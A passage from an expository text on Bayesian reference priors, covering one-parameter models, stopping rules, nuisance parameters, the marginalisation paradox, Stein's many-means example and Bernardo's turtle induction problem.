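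The exponential model is also one of the few in which we can carry out the general formula by hand, as Bernardo does. Start from a constant prior. The posterior from $k$ lifetimes with total $t$ has density $t^{k+1}\theta^k e^{-\theta t}/k!$. When $\theta$ is the true rate, the product $u=\theta t$ has a distribution that does not involve $\theta$. Substituting $t=u/\theta$ turns the log posterior density into

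$$-\log\theta+(k+1)\log u-u-\log k!\,,$$

and averaging over $u$ leaves $-\log\theta$ plus a constant. The formula therefore gives $1/\theta$ for every $k$, and the limit has nothing left to do.

### A binomial proportion

For one trial with success probability $\theta$, let $x$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The log likelihood is $x\log\theta+(1-x)\log(1-\theta)$. Minus its second derivative is $x/\theta^2+(1-x)/(1-\theta)^2$, and because $x$ averages $\theta$, the Fisher information is

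$$\frac1\theta+\frac1{1-\theta}=\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)} .$$

The square root of the Fisher information, normalized to integrate to one, is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior from the coin example. The shortcut of making the prior proportional to the reciprocal of the standard error gives the same result, because the proportion of heads in $k$ flips has standard error $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/k}$.

After $r$ successes in $m$ trials, the posterior is Beta$(r+\tfrac12,\,m-r+\tfrac12)$, with mean $(r+\tfrac12)/(m+1)$. It remains usable when there are no successes. For 0 successes in 12 trials, the posterior mean is 0.038. Bernardo contrasts this with a prior J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1948, $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1}$, which gives an improper posterior until the data contain at least one success and one failure.

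The log odds $\phi=\log[\theta/(1-\theta)]$ illustrate the change of scale. The derivative $d\theta/d\phi$ is $\theta(1-\theta)$, so multiplying the prior for $\theta$ by it gives $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ as the prior for $\phi$. Deriving the prior directly on the log-odds scale gives the same function, because the log likelihood of one trial is $x\phi-\log(1+e^\phi)$ and its Fisher information is $\theta(1-\theta)$, whose square root is the prior.

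### Location and scale models

Each reading from an instrument is an unknown length $\mu$ plus an error whose distribution does not depend on $\mu$. Adding 10 to both $\mu$ and every reading leaves the model unchanged. The reference prior must then have the same form for $\mu+10$ as for $\mu$, so Bernardo concludes that the prior is constant.

Symmetry alone doesn't quite determine the prior, because a prior matters only up to a constant factor, and shifting $\mu$ changes $e^{a\mu}$ only by such a factor. The general formula does determine it. If we start the formula from a constant prior, the posterior density at the true value has the same distribution for every $\mu$, so the formula gives a constant prior. Berger and colleagues derive the constant prior this way, and their argument also covers readings whose errors depend on one another.

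The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the posterior, so it covers Cauchy errors, which have no mean because extreme outliers are so common. It also covers the density $e^{-(x-\mu)}$ for $x>\mu$, whose posterior never becomes normal. The analyst still has to confirm that the constant prior is permissible. For a single reading, it is enough that the error density $f(t)$ falls off slightly faster than $1/|t|$, meaning that $|t|^{1+\varepsilon}f(t)$ goes to zero as $|t|$ grows, for some positive $\varepsilon$.

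Scale models need only one more step. Suppose a positive measurement has density $f(x/\sigma)/\sigma$. Taking logarithms turns multiplication by $\sigma$ into addition of $\log\sigma$, so $\log\sigma$ is a location parameter and its reference prior is constant. Changing back to $\sigma$ multiplies the density by $1/\sigma$:

$$\pi(\sigma)\;\propto\;\frac1\sigma .$$

The result for scale parameters applies to the standard deviation $\sigma$ of normal errors with known mean. An analyst who prefers the variance $v=\sigma^2$ gets the prior $1/v$, since $\log v = 2\log\sigma$. The result also applies to the failure rate $\theta$, because the mean lifetime $1/\theta$ is a scale parameter.

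For any model with one continuous parameter, we can also reverse this reasoning to find the scale on which the reference prior is constant. This scale is the integral of the prior, $\phi(\theta)=\int\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$. For the failure rate, it is $\log\theta$. Bernardo calls $\phi$ an approximate location parametrisation and notes that the posterior for $\phi$ often has good, simple approximations.

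### When the range of the data depends on the parameter

Suppose observations are uniform between 0 and an unknown upper limit $\theta$. An observation of 4.2 rules out every $\theta$ below 4.2, so the likelihood drops abruptly to zero there and the posterior never becomes normal. The Jeffreys rule also fails, because the log density of one observation is $-\log\theta$ and the formula for expected curvature gives $-1/\theta^2$, which has no real square root.

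The largest of $k$ observations, $t$, is a sufficient statistic and converges to $\theta$ as $k$ grows. Its density is $k\,t^{k-1}/\theta^k$. Setting $t=\theta$ gives $k/\theta$, so the reference prior is proportional to $1/\theta$. This is the expected result for a scale parameter, which $\theta$ is because changing it only stretches the data.

With $n$ observations the posterior is

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)=\frac{n\,t^n}{\theta^{\,n+1}},\qquad \theta>t,$$

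and the probability that $\theta$ exceeds some $u$ above $t$ is $(t/u)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit $u=t\times 20^{1/n}$. With ten observations and a largest value of 4.2, the limit is $4.2\times 20^{1/10}$, or about 5.67. A flat prior on $\theta$ would give about 5.86.

In 1997 Ghosal and Samanta found a general rule for models whose range only grows or only shrinks as the parameter increases, under conditions that Berger and colleagues summarise. The reference prior is the absolute value of the average slope of the log density,

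$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\left|\int p(x\mid\theta)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x\mid\theta)\,dx\right| .$$

In a regular model this average is zero. For the uniform model on $(0,\theta)$ it is $-1/\theta$, which confirms the prior.

Now let the observations be uniform between $\theta$ and $\theta^2$, with $\theta>1$. Both ends of the range increase with $\theta$, so the range for a larger $\theta$ does not contain the range for a smaller one, and the rule of Ghosal and Samanta does not apply. No symmetry helps either, so we need the general formula. Both the smallest observation $t_1$ and the largest $t_2$ carry information, because $\theta$ must lie between $\sqrt{t_2}$ and $t_1$.

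Berger and colleagues start it from a constant prior, which makes the posterior proportional to $(\theta^2-\theta)^{-k}$ between those two limits. For large $k$ the gaps $t_1-\theta$ and $\theta-\sqrt{t_2}$, each multiplied by $k$, behave like independent exponential variables with means $\theta(\theta-1)$ and $(\theta-1)/2$. Averaging the log posterior density over them gives

$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\frac{2\theta-1}{\theta(\theta-1)}\,\exp\!\left\{\psi\!\left(\frac{2\theta}{2\theta-1}\right)\right\},$$

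where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first factor is exactly what the rule of Ghosal and Samanta would have given if we had misapplied it. The second factor falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, as $\theta$ goes from 1 to infinity, so the misapplied rule would be well off. A change of scale would not have exposed the mistake, because the wrong prior transforms correctly too. The check catches errors of algebra but not the choice of an invalid route.

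Before they had this formula, Berger and colleagues computed the prior by simulation at nine values of $\theta$. The curve $1/(\theta-1)$ fitted the nine points almost perfectly, so they guessed, wrongly, that it was the reference prior. The two functions are close. When both are scaled to equal 1 at $\theta=2$, the exact prior is 2.10 at $\theta=1.5$, where the guess gives 2, and 0.098 at $\theta=10$, where the guess gives 0.111. Such a fit suggests a formula but does not prove it. The same caution applies to the triangular distribution, for which they have only a numerical fit and a heuristic argument.

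### Parameters that take separate values

When the unknown parameter is a count or label with finitely many distinguishable values, the reference prior is the candidate with the largest entropy. This is the uniform prior unless something restricts the choice of prior. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the same solution in 1968.

The entropy criterion is useful when people agree on something about the unknown parameter. Suppose a box holds three parts, and everybody accepts that the prior mean of the number of defective ones should be one. Among the distributions with that mean, the one with the largest entropy gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 defective parts the probabilities 0.421, 0.277, 0.182 and 0.120, which fall by a constant ratio.

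The entropy does not depend on the form of the model, including any structure that links one parameter value to the next, and this is sometimes a weakness. The problem is worse when there are infinitely many values. The uniform prior maximizes the entropy on every finite range, so the criterion suggests a constant prior on the whole list, which may not be permissible. Berger and colleagues discuss a model in which $\theta$ is a positive whole number and the data take one of three values, $2\theta$, $2\theta+1$ or $\theta/2$ rounded down, with equal probability. The constant prior is not permissible in this model, but $1/\theta$ is.

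Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2012), in *Objective Priors for Discrete Parameter Spaces*, propose embedding a problem with a discrete parameter in a continuous problem that preserves its structure, and then deriving the reference prior for the continuous problem. They explore four ways of embedding. Their applications include population size estimation, the hypergeometric distribution (sampling without replacement), and the binomial distribution.

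Embedding a discrete parameter in a continuous one can change the prior. Suppose a detector registers each of $N$ particles independently with known probability $p$, and $N$ is unknown. If we treat $N$ as continuous and estimate it by the average count divided by $p$, the standard error grows like $\sqrt N$, so the shortcut for regular models gives a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ instead of a constant. If the detector registers 10 particles and $p$ is one half, the constant prior gives a posterior mean of 21 for $N$, and $1/\sqrt N$ gives about 20.5. Different embeddings of the same problem can give different priors, so the method still leaves a choice. Consonni and colleagues include later work on discrete parameters in their review.

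### Stopping rules

For one parameter, the dependence of the reference prior on the design of the experiment has a simple form. Suppose observations arrive one at a time and a fixed rule decides when to stop, so the sample size $N$ is random. The Fisher information from the whole experiment is the information from one observation multiplied by the expected sample size. As Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, show, the prior therefore gains a factor:

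$$\pi_{\text{seq}}(\theta)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\mathrm E_\theta(N)}\;\pi_{\text{fixed}}(\theta).$$

If we count trials until the $r$-th success, the expected number of trials is $r/\theta$. Multiplying Beta(1/2, 1/2) by $\theta^{-1/2}$ gives $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, the prior that Bernardo recommends for this design. This prior puts more weight on small success rates because they make the experiment longer on average and therefore more informative.

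Suppose a researcher records 3 successes in 12 trials. If they fixed the 12 trials in advance, the posterior is Beta(3.5, 9.5), with mean 0.269. If they stopped at the third success, the posterior is Beta(3, 9.5), with mean 0.240. The means differ by about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation. With ten times as much data, 30 successes in 120 trials, the means are 0.252 and 0.249, and they differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation.

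The effect can be larger when investigators monitor a running total and stop when it reaches an upper or lower boundary. Sun and Berger consider a total that drifts at an unknown rate $\theta$ per unit of time, with variance one per unit of time. If the duration were fixed, the reference prior for $\theta$ would be constant. With boundaries at 10 and $-10$, the expected duration is 100 when there is no drift and 10 when the drift is 1, so the prior density at zero drift is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the density at a drift of 1.

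There is an independent reason to let the prior depend on the boundaries here. The constant prior gives the usual estimate of the drift, the final total divided by the time taken. Lawrence Brown showed that some other estimate has an average squared error at least as small for every drift and smaller for some. He recommended priors that fall like $1/|\theta|$ for large drifts, whereas the reference prior falls like $1/\sqrt{|\theta|}$. Sun and Berger reply that such comparisons depend heavily on the measure of error.

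Often the expected sample size has no formula. Sun and Berger then replace $\sqrt{\mathrm E(N)}$ by the average of $\sqrt N$, which is usually close. This allows a cheap sampling method in which each step simulates the experiment only once:

1. Draw a candidate value of $\theta$ from the posterior for a fixed sample size.
2. Simulate the sequential experiment once with that value and record its sample size $N'$.
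3. Move to the candidate with probability $\sqrt{N'/N}$, or with certainty if that exceeds one, where $N$ is the recorded size for the current value. Otherwise stay.

The original paper prints the ratio upside down. Implemented as printed, the rule would favour parameter values that make the experiment short, which is the opposite of what the prior requires.

### The likelihood principle

The likelihood is proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$ whether the researcher fixed 12 trials or waited for the third success. The likelihood principle holds that the likelihood function for the observed data contains all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity. With one fixed prior, proportional likelihoods give the same posterior, but reference analysis gives a different posterior for each design.

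The objection is more fundamental for subjective Bayesians, who regard the irrelevance of stopping rules as one of the main advantages of Bayesian over classical methods. A classical analysis depends on data that might have occurred but did not, and so on what the experimenter intended to do. Two laboratories with identical records of 12 trials could reach different conclusions only because one of them had planned to stop at the third success. A Bayesian analysis with a fixed prior avoids this problem, but one with a reference prior does not, because the prior itself depends on the stopping rule.

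Bernardo agrees that reference priors can seem incompatible with the likelihood principle. One of his replies is that the principle applies after the data are in, whereas the analyst derives a reference prior before seeing them. This reply is weak by itself, because the posterior depends on whatever the prior depended on. His stronger reply is that the prior is part of a "what if" question about this particular experiment and does not state anybody's beliefs. He adds that a reference prior, which is often improper, is only a technical device for reaching the posterior, and that only the posterior can be interpreted as probability.

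He also points out that someone who plans to continue until the third success assumes that three successes will certainly come, and so excludes a success rate of zero, whereas someone who plans 12 trials doesn't assume this. Scientific reports normally have to describe the design anyway, so the information the method needs should be available.

The disagreement is therefore about what a prior is for. Anyone who wants a posterior to represent a person's rational belief has good reason to reject a prior that changes with the stopping rule. The dependence is tolerable if the posterior is meant as a standard way of reporting what an experiment showed, but the analyst must then know why the sampling stopped. If no record of the reason exists, the analyst can follow Bernardo's advice and report reference posteriors for a range of plausible designs. Readers would then have both 0.269 and 0.240,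 and could see how much the result depends on why the sampling stopped.

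## Choosing the quantity of interest when there are several parameters

The model alone determines the reference prior when there is one unknown parameter, but when there are several, the analyst must also choose the quantity of interest. A prior that maximises the information expected from the data about a mean, for example, may be a poor choice for the ratio of that mean to the standard deviation. Maximising the missing information about all the parameters jointly would avoid this choice, but in regular models it often gives the multivariate Jeffreys prior. Berger and colleagues know of no model with several parameters in which anyone has shown that prior to be satisfactory, and Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, also finds many problems with it when there are nuisance parameters. Berger and Bernardo instead apply the one-parameter method to each parameter in turn.

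### The sequential procedure

Let $\theta$ be the quantity of interest and $\lambda$ a single nuisance parameter.

1. Hold $\theta$ fixed, so that $\lambda$ is the only unknown, and derive its reference prior $\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)$.
2. Average the likelihood over $\lambda$ with this prior, which leaves a model $p(x\mid\theta)=\int p(x\mid\theta,\lambda)\,\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)\,d\lambda$ with one parameter.
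3. Derive the reference prior $\pi(\theta)$ for that model.
4. Multiply the two: the joint prior is $\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)$.

In regular models the analyst can read both factors from the Fisher information, which is now a $2\times2$ matrix $I(\theta,\lambda)$, and from its inverse $V(\theta,\lambda)$. The entry $I_{\lambda\lambda}$ measures how sharply one observation locates $\lambda$ when we already know $\theta$. The entry $V_{\theta\theta}$, divided by the number of observations, is the large-sample variance of the posterior for $\theta$ when we do not know $\lambda$. The formulas are

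$$\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)=\frac{\sqrt{I_{\lambda\lambda}(\theta,\lambda)}}{c(\theta)},\qquad c(\theta)=\int\sqrt{I_{\lambda\lambda}(\theta,\lambda)}\,d\lambda,$$

$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\int\pi(\lambda\mid\theta)\,\log\frac{1}{\sqrt{V_{\theta\theta}(\theta,\lambda)}}\,d\lambda\right\}.$$

The formula for $\pi(\theta)$ extends the one-parameter shortcut, in which the prior is the reciprocal of the large-sample standard deviation. That standard deviation may now depend on $\lambda$, so the formula averages its logarithm over $\lambda$.

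The determinant of the Fisher matrix equals $I_{\lambda\lambda}/V_{\theta\theta}$, so the multivariate Jeffreys prior is the product $\sqrt{I_{\lambda\lambda}}\times 1/\sqrt{V_{\theta\theta}}$. The sequential procedure uses the same two factors, but it scales the factor for $\lambda$ to total mass one at every $\theta$ and averages $\lambda$ out of the factor for $\theta$.

Often $c(\theta)$ is infinite, which makes the averaged model in step 2 invalid. The analyst instead carries out the steps on a bounded range of $\lambda$, widens the range, and takes the limit. Bernardo warns that the answer may depend on how the ranges grow, and recommends choosing one natural sequence of ranges for the whole model and using it for every quantity of interest.

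A shortcut often makes the ranges unnecessary. Suppose that the possible values of $\lambda$ do not depend on $\theta$, and that both factors split into a part for each parameter:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{V_{\theta\theta}}}=f_0(\theta)\,g_0(\lambda),\qquad \sqrt{I_{\lambda\lambda}}=f_1(\theta)\,g_1(\lambda).$$

The joint reference prior is then $f_0(\theta)\,g_1(\lambda)$. Scaling the conditional prior to total mass one removes $f_1(\theta)$, and averaging over $\lambda$ turns $g_0(\lambda)$ into a constant. Bernardo and Ramón show that this result holds even when the conditional prior is improper.

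Opinion polls provide an example. Suppose 55 respondents support party A, 45 support party B, and the rest support others or nobody. The quantity of interest is the ratio $\theta$ of A's support to B's. Take as nuisance parameter the share $\lambda$ of voters who support either party. Among those voters, a fraction $\theta/(1+\theta)$ choose A. The Fisher matrix for one respondent is diagonal, with

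$$I_{\lambda\lambda}=\frac{1}{\lambda(1-\lambda)},\qquad I_{\theta\theta}=\frac{1}{V_{\theta\theta}}=\frac{\lambda}{\theta(1+\theta)^2}.$$

Both factors separate into a function of $\theta$ times a function of $\lambda$, so the prior is $\theta^{-1/2}(1+\theta)^{-1}$ for the ratio $\theta$ times $\lambda^{-1/2}(1-\lambda)^{-1/2}$ for the share $\lambda$. Bernardo uses B's share as the nuisance parameter and gets the same prior for $\theta$, because rewriting the nuisance parameter never changes the result. The posterior probability that A leads B is 0.841 whether the pollster interviewed 100 or 10,000 people, since respondents who support neither party provide no information about the ratio.

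With more parameters, the analyst ranks them $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$ in order of importance, with the quantity of interest first. The analyst derives the prior for $\omega_m$ given all the others, averages $\omega_m$ out, does the same for $\omega_{m-1}$, and continues up to $\omega_1$. In the regular case, let $V_j$ be the top left $j\times j$ block of $V$, and let $h_j$ be the bottom right element of $V_j^{-1}$. This element measures how well the data locate $\omega_j$ when we know the parameters ranked above it but not those ranked below it. Then $\pi(\omega_m\mid\omega_1,\dots,\omega_{m-1})\propto\sqrt{h_m}$, and for $j<m$

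$$\pi(\omega_j\mid\omega_1,\dots,\omega_{j-1})\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\int\log\sqrt{h_j}\;\prod_{l>j}\pi(\omega_l\mid\omega_1,\dots,\omega_{l-1})\,d\omega_{j+1}\cdots d\omega_m\right\}.$$

The joint prior is the product of all these factors, and bounded ranges are again necessary when some of them are improper.

The ranking of the nuisance parameters can affect the result, but Bernardo reports that in most problems it does not change the posterior for the quantity of interest. Many analysts derive a joint prior for all the nuisance parameters as one group, which is easier. Berger and colleagues still recommend treating the parameters one at a time, because the one-parameter solution is the one that every approach supports.

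### The normal mean and standard deviation

Take $n$ readings from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and unknown standard deviation $\sigma$. The Fisher matrix for one reading and its inverse are

$$I(\mu,\sigma)=\begin{pmatrix}1/\sigma^2&0\\0&2/\sigma^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad V(\mu,\sigma)=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma^2&0\\0&\sigma^2/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the mean is of interest, $\sqrt{I_{\sigma\sigma}}$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, and $1/\sqrt{V_{\mu\mu}}=1/\sigma$ contains no $\mu$, so the shortcut gives the prior $1/\sigma$. If the standard deviation is of interest, $\sqrt{I_{\mu\mu}}$ contains no $\mu$, and $1/\sqrt{V_{\sigma\sigma}}$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so the prior is again $1/\sigma$. In every model of the form $f\big((x-\mu)/\sigma\big)/\sigma$, the prior is the same whichever parameter is of interest, whatever the shape of $f$. The posterior is proper only with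 at least two readings, since one reading gives no information about the spread.

The resulting posterior for the mean is a Student $t$ distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails. The tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. A prior of the form $\sigma^{-a}$ gives $n+a-2$ degrees of freedom. The reference prior has $a=1$ and so gives $n-1$, which matches the classical $t$ interval, where estimating the mean uses one of the $n$ degrees of freedom.

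The multivariate Jeffreys prior is $1/\sigma^2$, the product of two factors of $1/\sigma$. It gives $n$ degrees of freedom, with none lost for estimating the mean. The error is large with two readings. If they are 9 and 11, the reference prior gives the 95% interval $10\pm12.7$, and the multivariate Jeffreys prior gives $10\pm3.0$. Over many repetitions, the Jeffreys intervals contain the true mean only about 80% of the time.

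The extra factor $1/\sigma$ comes from maximising the information about both parameters together. Readings with a small spread give a more precise estimate of the mean, so a prior that puts more weight on small values of $\sigma$ raises the total expected information. This prior makes the data appear less noisy than they are. The sequential procedure avoids this problem by fixing the prior for $\sigma$ given $\mu$ before taking into account the information the data provide about $\mu$.

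More nuisance parameters make the problem worse. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 objects twice each with the same instrument. The reference prior is still $1/\sigma$, and the posterior for the variance has 1,000 degrees of freedom, 2,000 readings less one for each unknown mean. Under the multivariate Jeffreys prior, $\sigma^{-1001}$, the posterior has all 2,000 degrees of freedom and concentrates around half the true variance. Jeffreys was unhappy with the result of his general rule for a single mean. He departed from it and recommended $1/\sigma$, which he justified by treating the mean and the standard deviation separately.

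### The ratio of mean to standard deviation

Now let the quantity of interest be $\phi=\mu/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero. With $\sigma$ as the nuisance parameter, the matrices become

$$I(\phi,\sigma)=\begin{pmatrix}1&\phi/\sigma\\ \phi/\sigma&(2+\phi^2)/\sigma^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad V_{\phi\phi}=1+\tfrac12\phi^2 .$$

Both factors split, and the reference prior is

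$$\pi(\phi,\sigma)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\phi^2/2}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi(\mu,\sigma)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+\mu^2/2}}$$

in the original parameters. It differs from $1/\sigma$, although the model and the data are the same. An analyst who used $1/\sigma$ here would run into a contradiction that troubled Bayesian statisticians in the 1970s.

### The marginalisation paradox

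The simplest case comes from a 1972 paper by Stone and Dawid. An engineer runs two different components until they fail. The first has failure rate $\theta\phi$ and lasts $x$ hours, and the second has failure rate $\phi$ and lasts $y$ hours. The quantity of interest is $\theta$, the ratio of the two rates. The engineer chooses some prior $\pi(\theta)$ and a flat prior for $\phi$.

An analyst who knows both lifetimes averages over $\phi$ and, writing $z=y/x$, obtains the posterior that *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) derives:

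$$\pi(\theta\mid x,y)\;\propto\;\frac{\theta\,\pi(\theta)}{(\theta+z)^3}.$$

The data enter only through the ratio $z$. So consider a colleague who learns only $z$. The distribution of $z$ depends on $\theta$ alone, with density $\theta/(\theta+z)^2$, so the colleague needs no prior for $\phi$. As *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) sets out, this posterior is

$$\pi(\theta\mid z)\;\propto\;\frac{\theta\,\pi(\theta)}{(\theta+z)^2}.$$

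Both analysts use the same prior for $\theta$ and use the data only through $z$, yet they disagree. The colleague cannot remove the disagreement by choosing another prior for $\theta$, because that prior would have to contain the factor $1/(\theta+z)$, which depends on the data. For example, if $\pi(\theta)=1/\theta$ and both components last equally long, the colleague gives probability $1/2$ to the first component having the higher failure rate, as symmetry suggests, while the analyst with the full data gives it $1/4$.

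Dawid, Stone and Zidek showed in 1973 that marginalization paradoxes are common. *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007) describes the general pattern. The posterior for the quantity of interest depends on the data only through some statistic, and the distribution of that statistic depends only on the quantity of interest. Yet no prior for that quantity, combined with the distribution of the statistic, gives the posterior. The paradox requires some symmetry in the model, but it occurs in ordinary models.

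With a proper prior, the paradox cannot arise, because a posterior that depends on the data only through $z$ must equal the posterior given $z$ alone. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* explains that this result extends to improper priors only under a condition on the distribution of $z$, which fails here because the flat prior gives every value of $z$ infinite total mass. If the flat prior is cut off at a large value $L$, half its mass lies between $L/2$ and $L$, so with typical data the cutoff affects the posterior, which then depends on both lifetimes and not only on their ratio. Raising $L$ doesn't help, since half the mass still lies within a factor of two of the new limit.

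The reference prior for $\theta$ in this model is $1/(\theta\phi)$. With $1/\phi$ instead of the flat prior, averaging over $\phi$ gives a power of 2 rather than 3, and the two analysts agree.

The normal ratio works in the same way. The relevant statistic is $t=\sum x_i/\sqrt{\sum x_i^2}$, whose distribution depends only on $\phi=\mu/\sigma$. Seen as a function of $\phi$, its density is proportional to

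$$e^{-n\phi^2/2}\int_0^\infty u^{\,n-1}\,e^{-u^2/2+\phi t u}\,du .$$

Under the prior $1/\sigma$, the posterior for $\phi$ has the same expression as the density of $t$, except that $u^{\,n-2}$ replaces $u^{\,n-1}$. No prior for $\phi$ multiplied by the density of $t$ can give this posterior for every $t$. The reference prior for the ratio restores $u^{\,n-1}$, so its posterior is proportional to the density of $t$ times $1/\sqrt{1+\phi^2/2}$. Bernardo's *Selected Publications* include a 1977 paper, in Spanish, that solves the paradox for the coefficient of variation $\sigma/\mu$, two years before the general method appeared.

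Statisticians drew different lessons from the paradox. Lindley, in the published discussion of the 1973 paper, concluded that statisticians should stop using improper priors. Edwin Jaynes and Hirotugu Akaike doubted that the paradox had any general significance, and Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology*, answered a later charge that their first example contained a flaw. *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors* takes the middle position stated in its title. Bernardo drew the conclusion behind reference priors, that statisticians could agree only on a separate prior for each quantity of interest. His conclusion doesn't depend on who is right about improper priors in general, since the reference prior for the ratio is improper and gives consistent answers. Bernardo wrote in 1997 that the evidence suggested the sequential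 procedure always avoids the paradox, but that the claim needed more research.

### Stein's example of many normal means

Stein's example, mentioned in the first section, shows that a prior poorly suited to the question can give a badly wrong answer. A laboratory takes one reading of each of 1,000 unknown means, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. All the means equal 1, but the analyst doesn't know this. The quantity of interest is the average of their squares, which is also 1.

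Under a flat prior, the posterior for each mean is normal, centred on its reading $x_i$, with standard deviation 1. This is a sensible answer about any single mean. The posterior mean of the average square, however, is

$$1+\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}x_i^2 .$$

The measurement errors make the average squared reading about $1+1=2$, and the posterior variance of each mean adds another 1, so the posterior is centred near 3. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(2+4\times2)/1000}$, or about 0.1, which puts its centre about twenty standard deviations from the true value. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) point out in *Overall Objective Priors* that adding more means narrows the posterior but leaves it centred on the true value plus 2. The flat prior is also the multivariate Jeffreys prior in this model, so Jeffreys' rule gives the same result.

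As with ten means, the cause is the implied density for the sum $S=\sum\mu_i^2$. That density is now proportional to $S^{499}$, which favors large sums more strongly, and 1,000 noisy readings cannot outweigh it.

To derive the reference prior, describe the 1,000 means by their distance from the origin, $r=\sqrt S$, and by a direction in 1,000-dimensional space. The direction is the nuisance parameter. Given $r$, its reference prior is uniform over all directions, which is proper. The readings locate $r$ equally well whatever its value and direction, since $V_{rr}=1$, so the reference prior for $r$ is constant. In terms of $S$ this is $S^{-1/2}$, and the posterior is

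$$\pi(S\mid x)\;\propto\;S^{-1/2}\,\chi^2(T\mid 1000,\,S),\qquad T=\sum x_i^2,$$

where the second factor is the noncentral chi-squared density, the distribution of a sum of squared normal readings whose means have squares adding to $S$. With an average squared reading of 2, this posterior puts the average square of the means close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

This prior is not a general improvement on the flat one, which remains the reference prior for a single mean. For a single mean, this prior would pull each reading about halfway to zero, so an object with a reading of 3 would get an estimate of about 1.5. That estimate would depend on the other 999 readings, which are unrelated to this object under the model.

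### The turtles

In Bernardo's induction example, the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of the quantity of interest. Zoologists catch 225 turtles at random on an island with $N=10{,}000$ turtles, find the same unusual trait in every one, and want to know the probability that all 10,000 have it.

The unknown is the number $R$ of turtles with the trait, which can take any value from 0 to 10,000. If $R$ itself is the quantity of interest, the reference prior for a list of separate values is uniform. The posterior probability that $R=N$ is then

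$$\frac{n+1}{N+1}=\frac{226}{10{,}001}\approx0.02 .$$

Under this posterior, the trait is almost certainly nearly universal, and the next captured turtle has it with probability $226/227$, or 0.996. But the expected number of exceptions among the 9,775 unexamined turtles is about 43, so the probability that there are none is low.

If the question is whether all the turtles have the trait, the quantity of interest has only two values, yes and no. Its reference prior gives each of them probability $1/2$. The other half of the mass, for "no", is then spread evenly over $R=0,\dots,N-1$. The posterior probability that all the turtles have the trait becomes

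$$\left[1+\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1-\frac nN\right)\right]^{-1}\approx0.996 .$$

For large $N$ this is close to $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so the population size hardly matters. Scientists who see a regularity hold in hundreds of random cases usually come to believe it, and Bernardo counts this agreement in favour of the second prior. Jeffreys had reached a similar position decades earlier by arguing that any clearly stated natural law deserves a positive prior probability that does not shrink as the population grows.

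Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009) later revised both numbers in *Natural Induction*. They argued that $R$ is a count, not just a label, so its prior should agree with the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for a proportion when the population is large. That prior gives more weight than the uniform one to values of $R$ near 0 and near $N$. The lower row of this table shows the results of their formulas for 225 turtles out of 10,000.

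| Prior for $R$ where the question leaves it open | Question: how many have the trait? | Question: do all have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.02 | 0.996 |
| Matched to Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.15 | 0.97 |

The figure of 225 comes from Bernardo's 2005 version of a question that a zoologist once asked him in the Galápagos Islands. According to the 2009 paper, the zoologist had marked 55 giant tortoises on a small island with a population of 150 to 250, and all 55 had a modified shell. At the time, Bernardo gave a probability of 0.986 to 0.989. The revised prior gives 0.960 to 0.970.

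The published comments on the 2009 paper show that the result still depends heavily on the prior for the case in which not every animal has the trait. F. Javier Girón and Elías Moreno objected that this prior gives too much weight to populations in which the trait is rare, which the sample of 55 tortoises immediately rules out. They tried a family of priors that concentrate closer to "all", and for a large population the probability that every tortoise has the modified shell then ranged from 0.586 to 0.869. Lindley was struck that a small change in the prior changed the answer so much. Brunero Liseo accepted the prior probability of one half for "all" when that hypothesis has a physical meaning, such as the absence of a mutation. He pointed out that in other surveys the reasonable hypothesis is that nearly all the animals have the trait, and the method must then be applied to a different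 question.

### Should a prior depend on the question?

Subjective Bayesians object to the prior's dependence on the quantity of interest, as they do to its dependence on the stopping rule, because what a zoologist knows about turtles does not change when a colleague asks a different question about them. The objection also applies to the normal model, where beliefs about the mean and standard deviation already imply a belief about their ratio.

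Bernardo agrees that beliefs should not depend on interests, but he again replies that the prior belongs to a "what if" question, which here changes with the quantity of interest. He adds that a prior that is vague about one quantity may be very precise about another. In Stein's example, no single prior can be vague about each of the 1,000 means and also about the sum of their squares. *Overall Objective Priors*, by Berger and colleagues, argues that letting the prior depend on the quantity of interest has proved necessary in practice to avoid marginalisation paradoxes and to obtain intervals that contain the true value as often as they should.

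The reply is sound, but it limits what reference posteriors can do. Suppose the zoologists ask whether exactly one turtle lacks the trait. The method also gives this hypothesis a prior probability of one half. A sample of 225 misses a single exception among 10,000 turtles 97.75% of the time, so the posterior probability, with the uniform version of the prior, is again about 0.996. The method thus gives a probability of 0.996 both to all the turtles having the trait and to exactly one lacking it. Each number is correct as an answer to its own "what if" question, but nobody could hold both as beliefs or bet on both, because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive hypotheses can't sum to more than 1.

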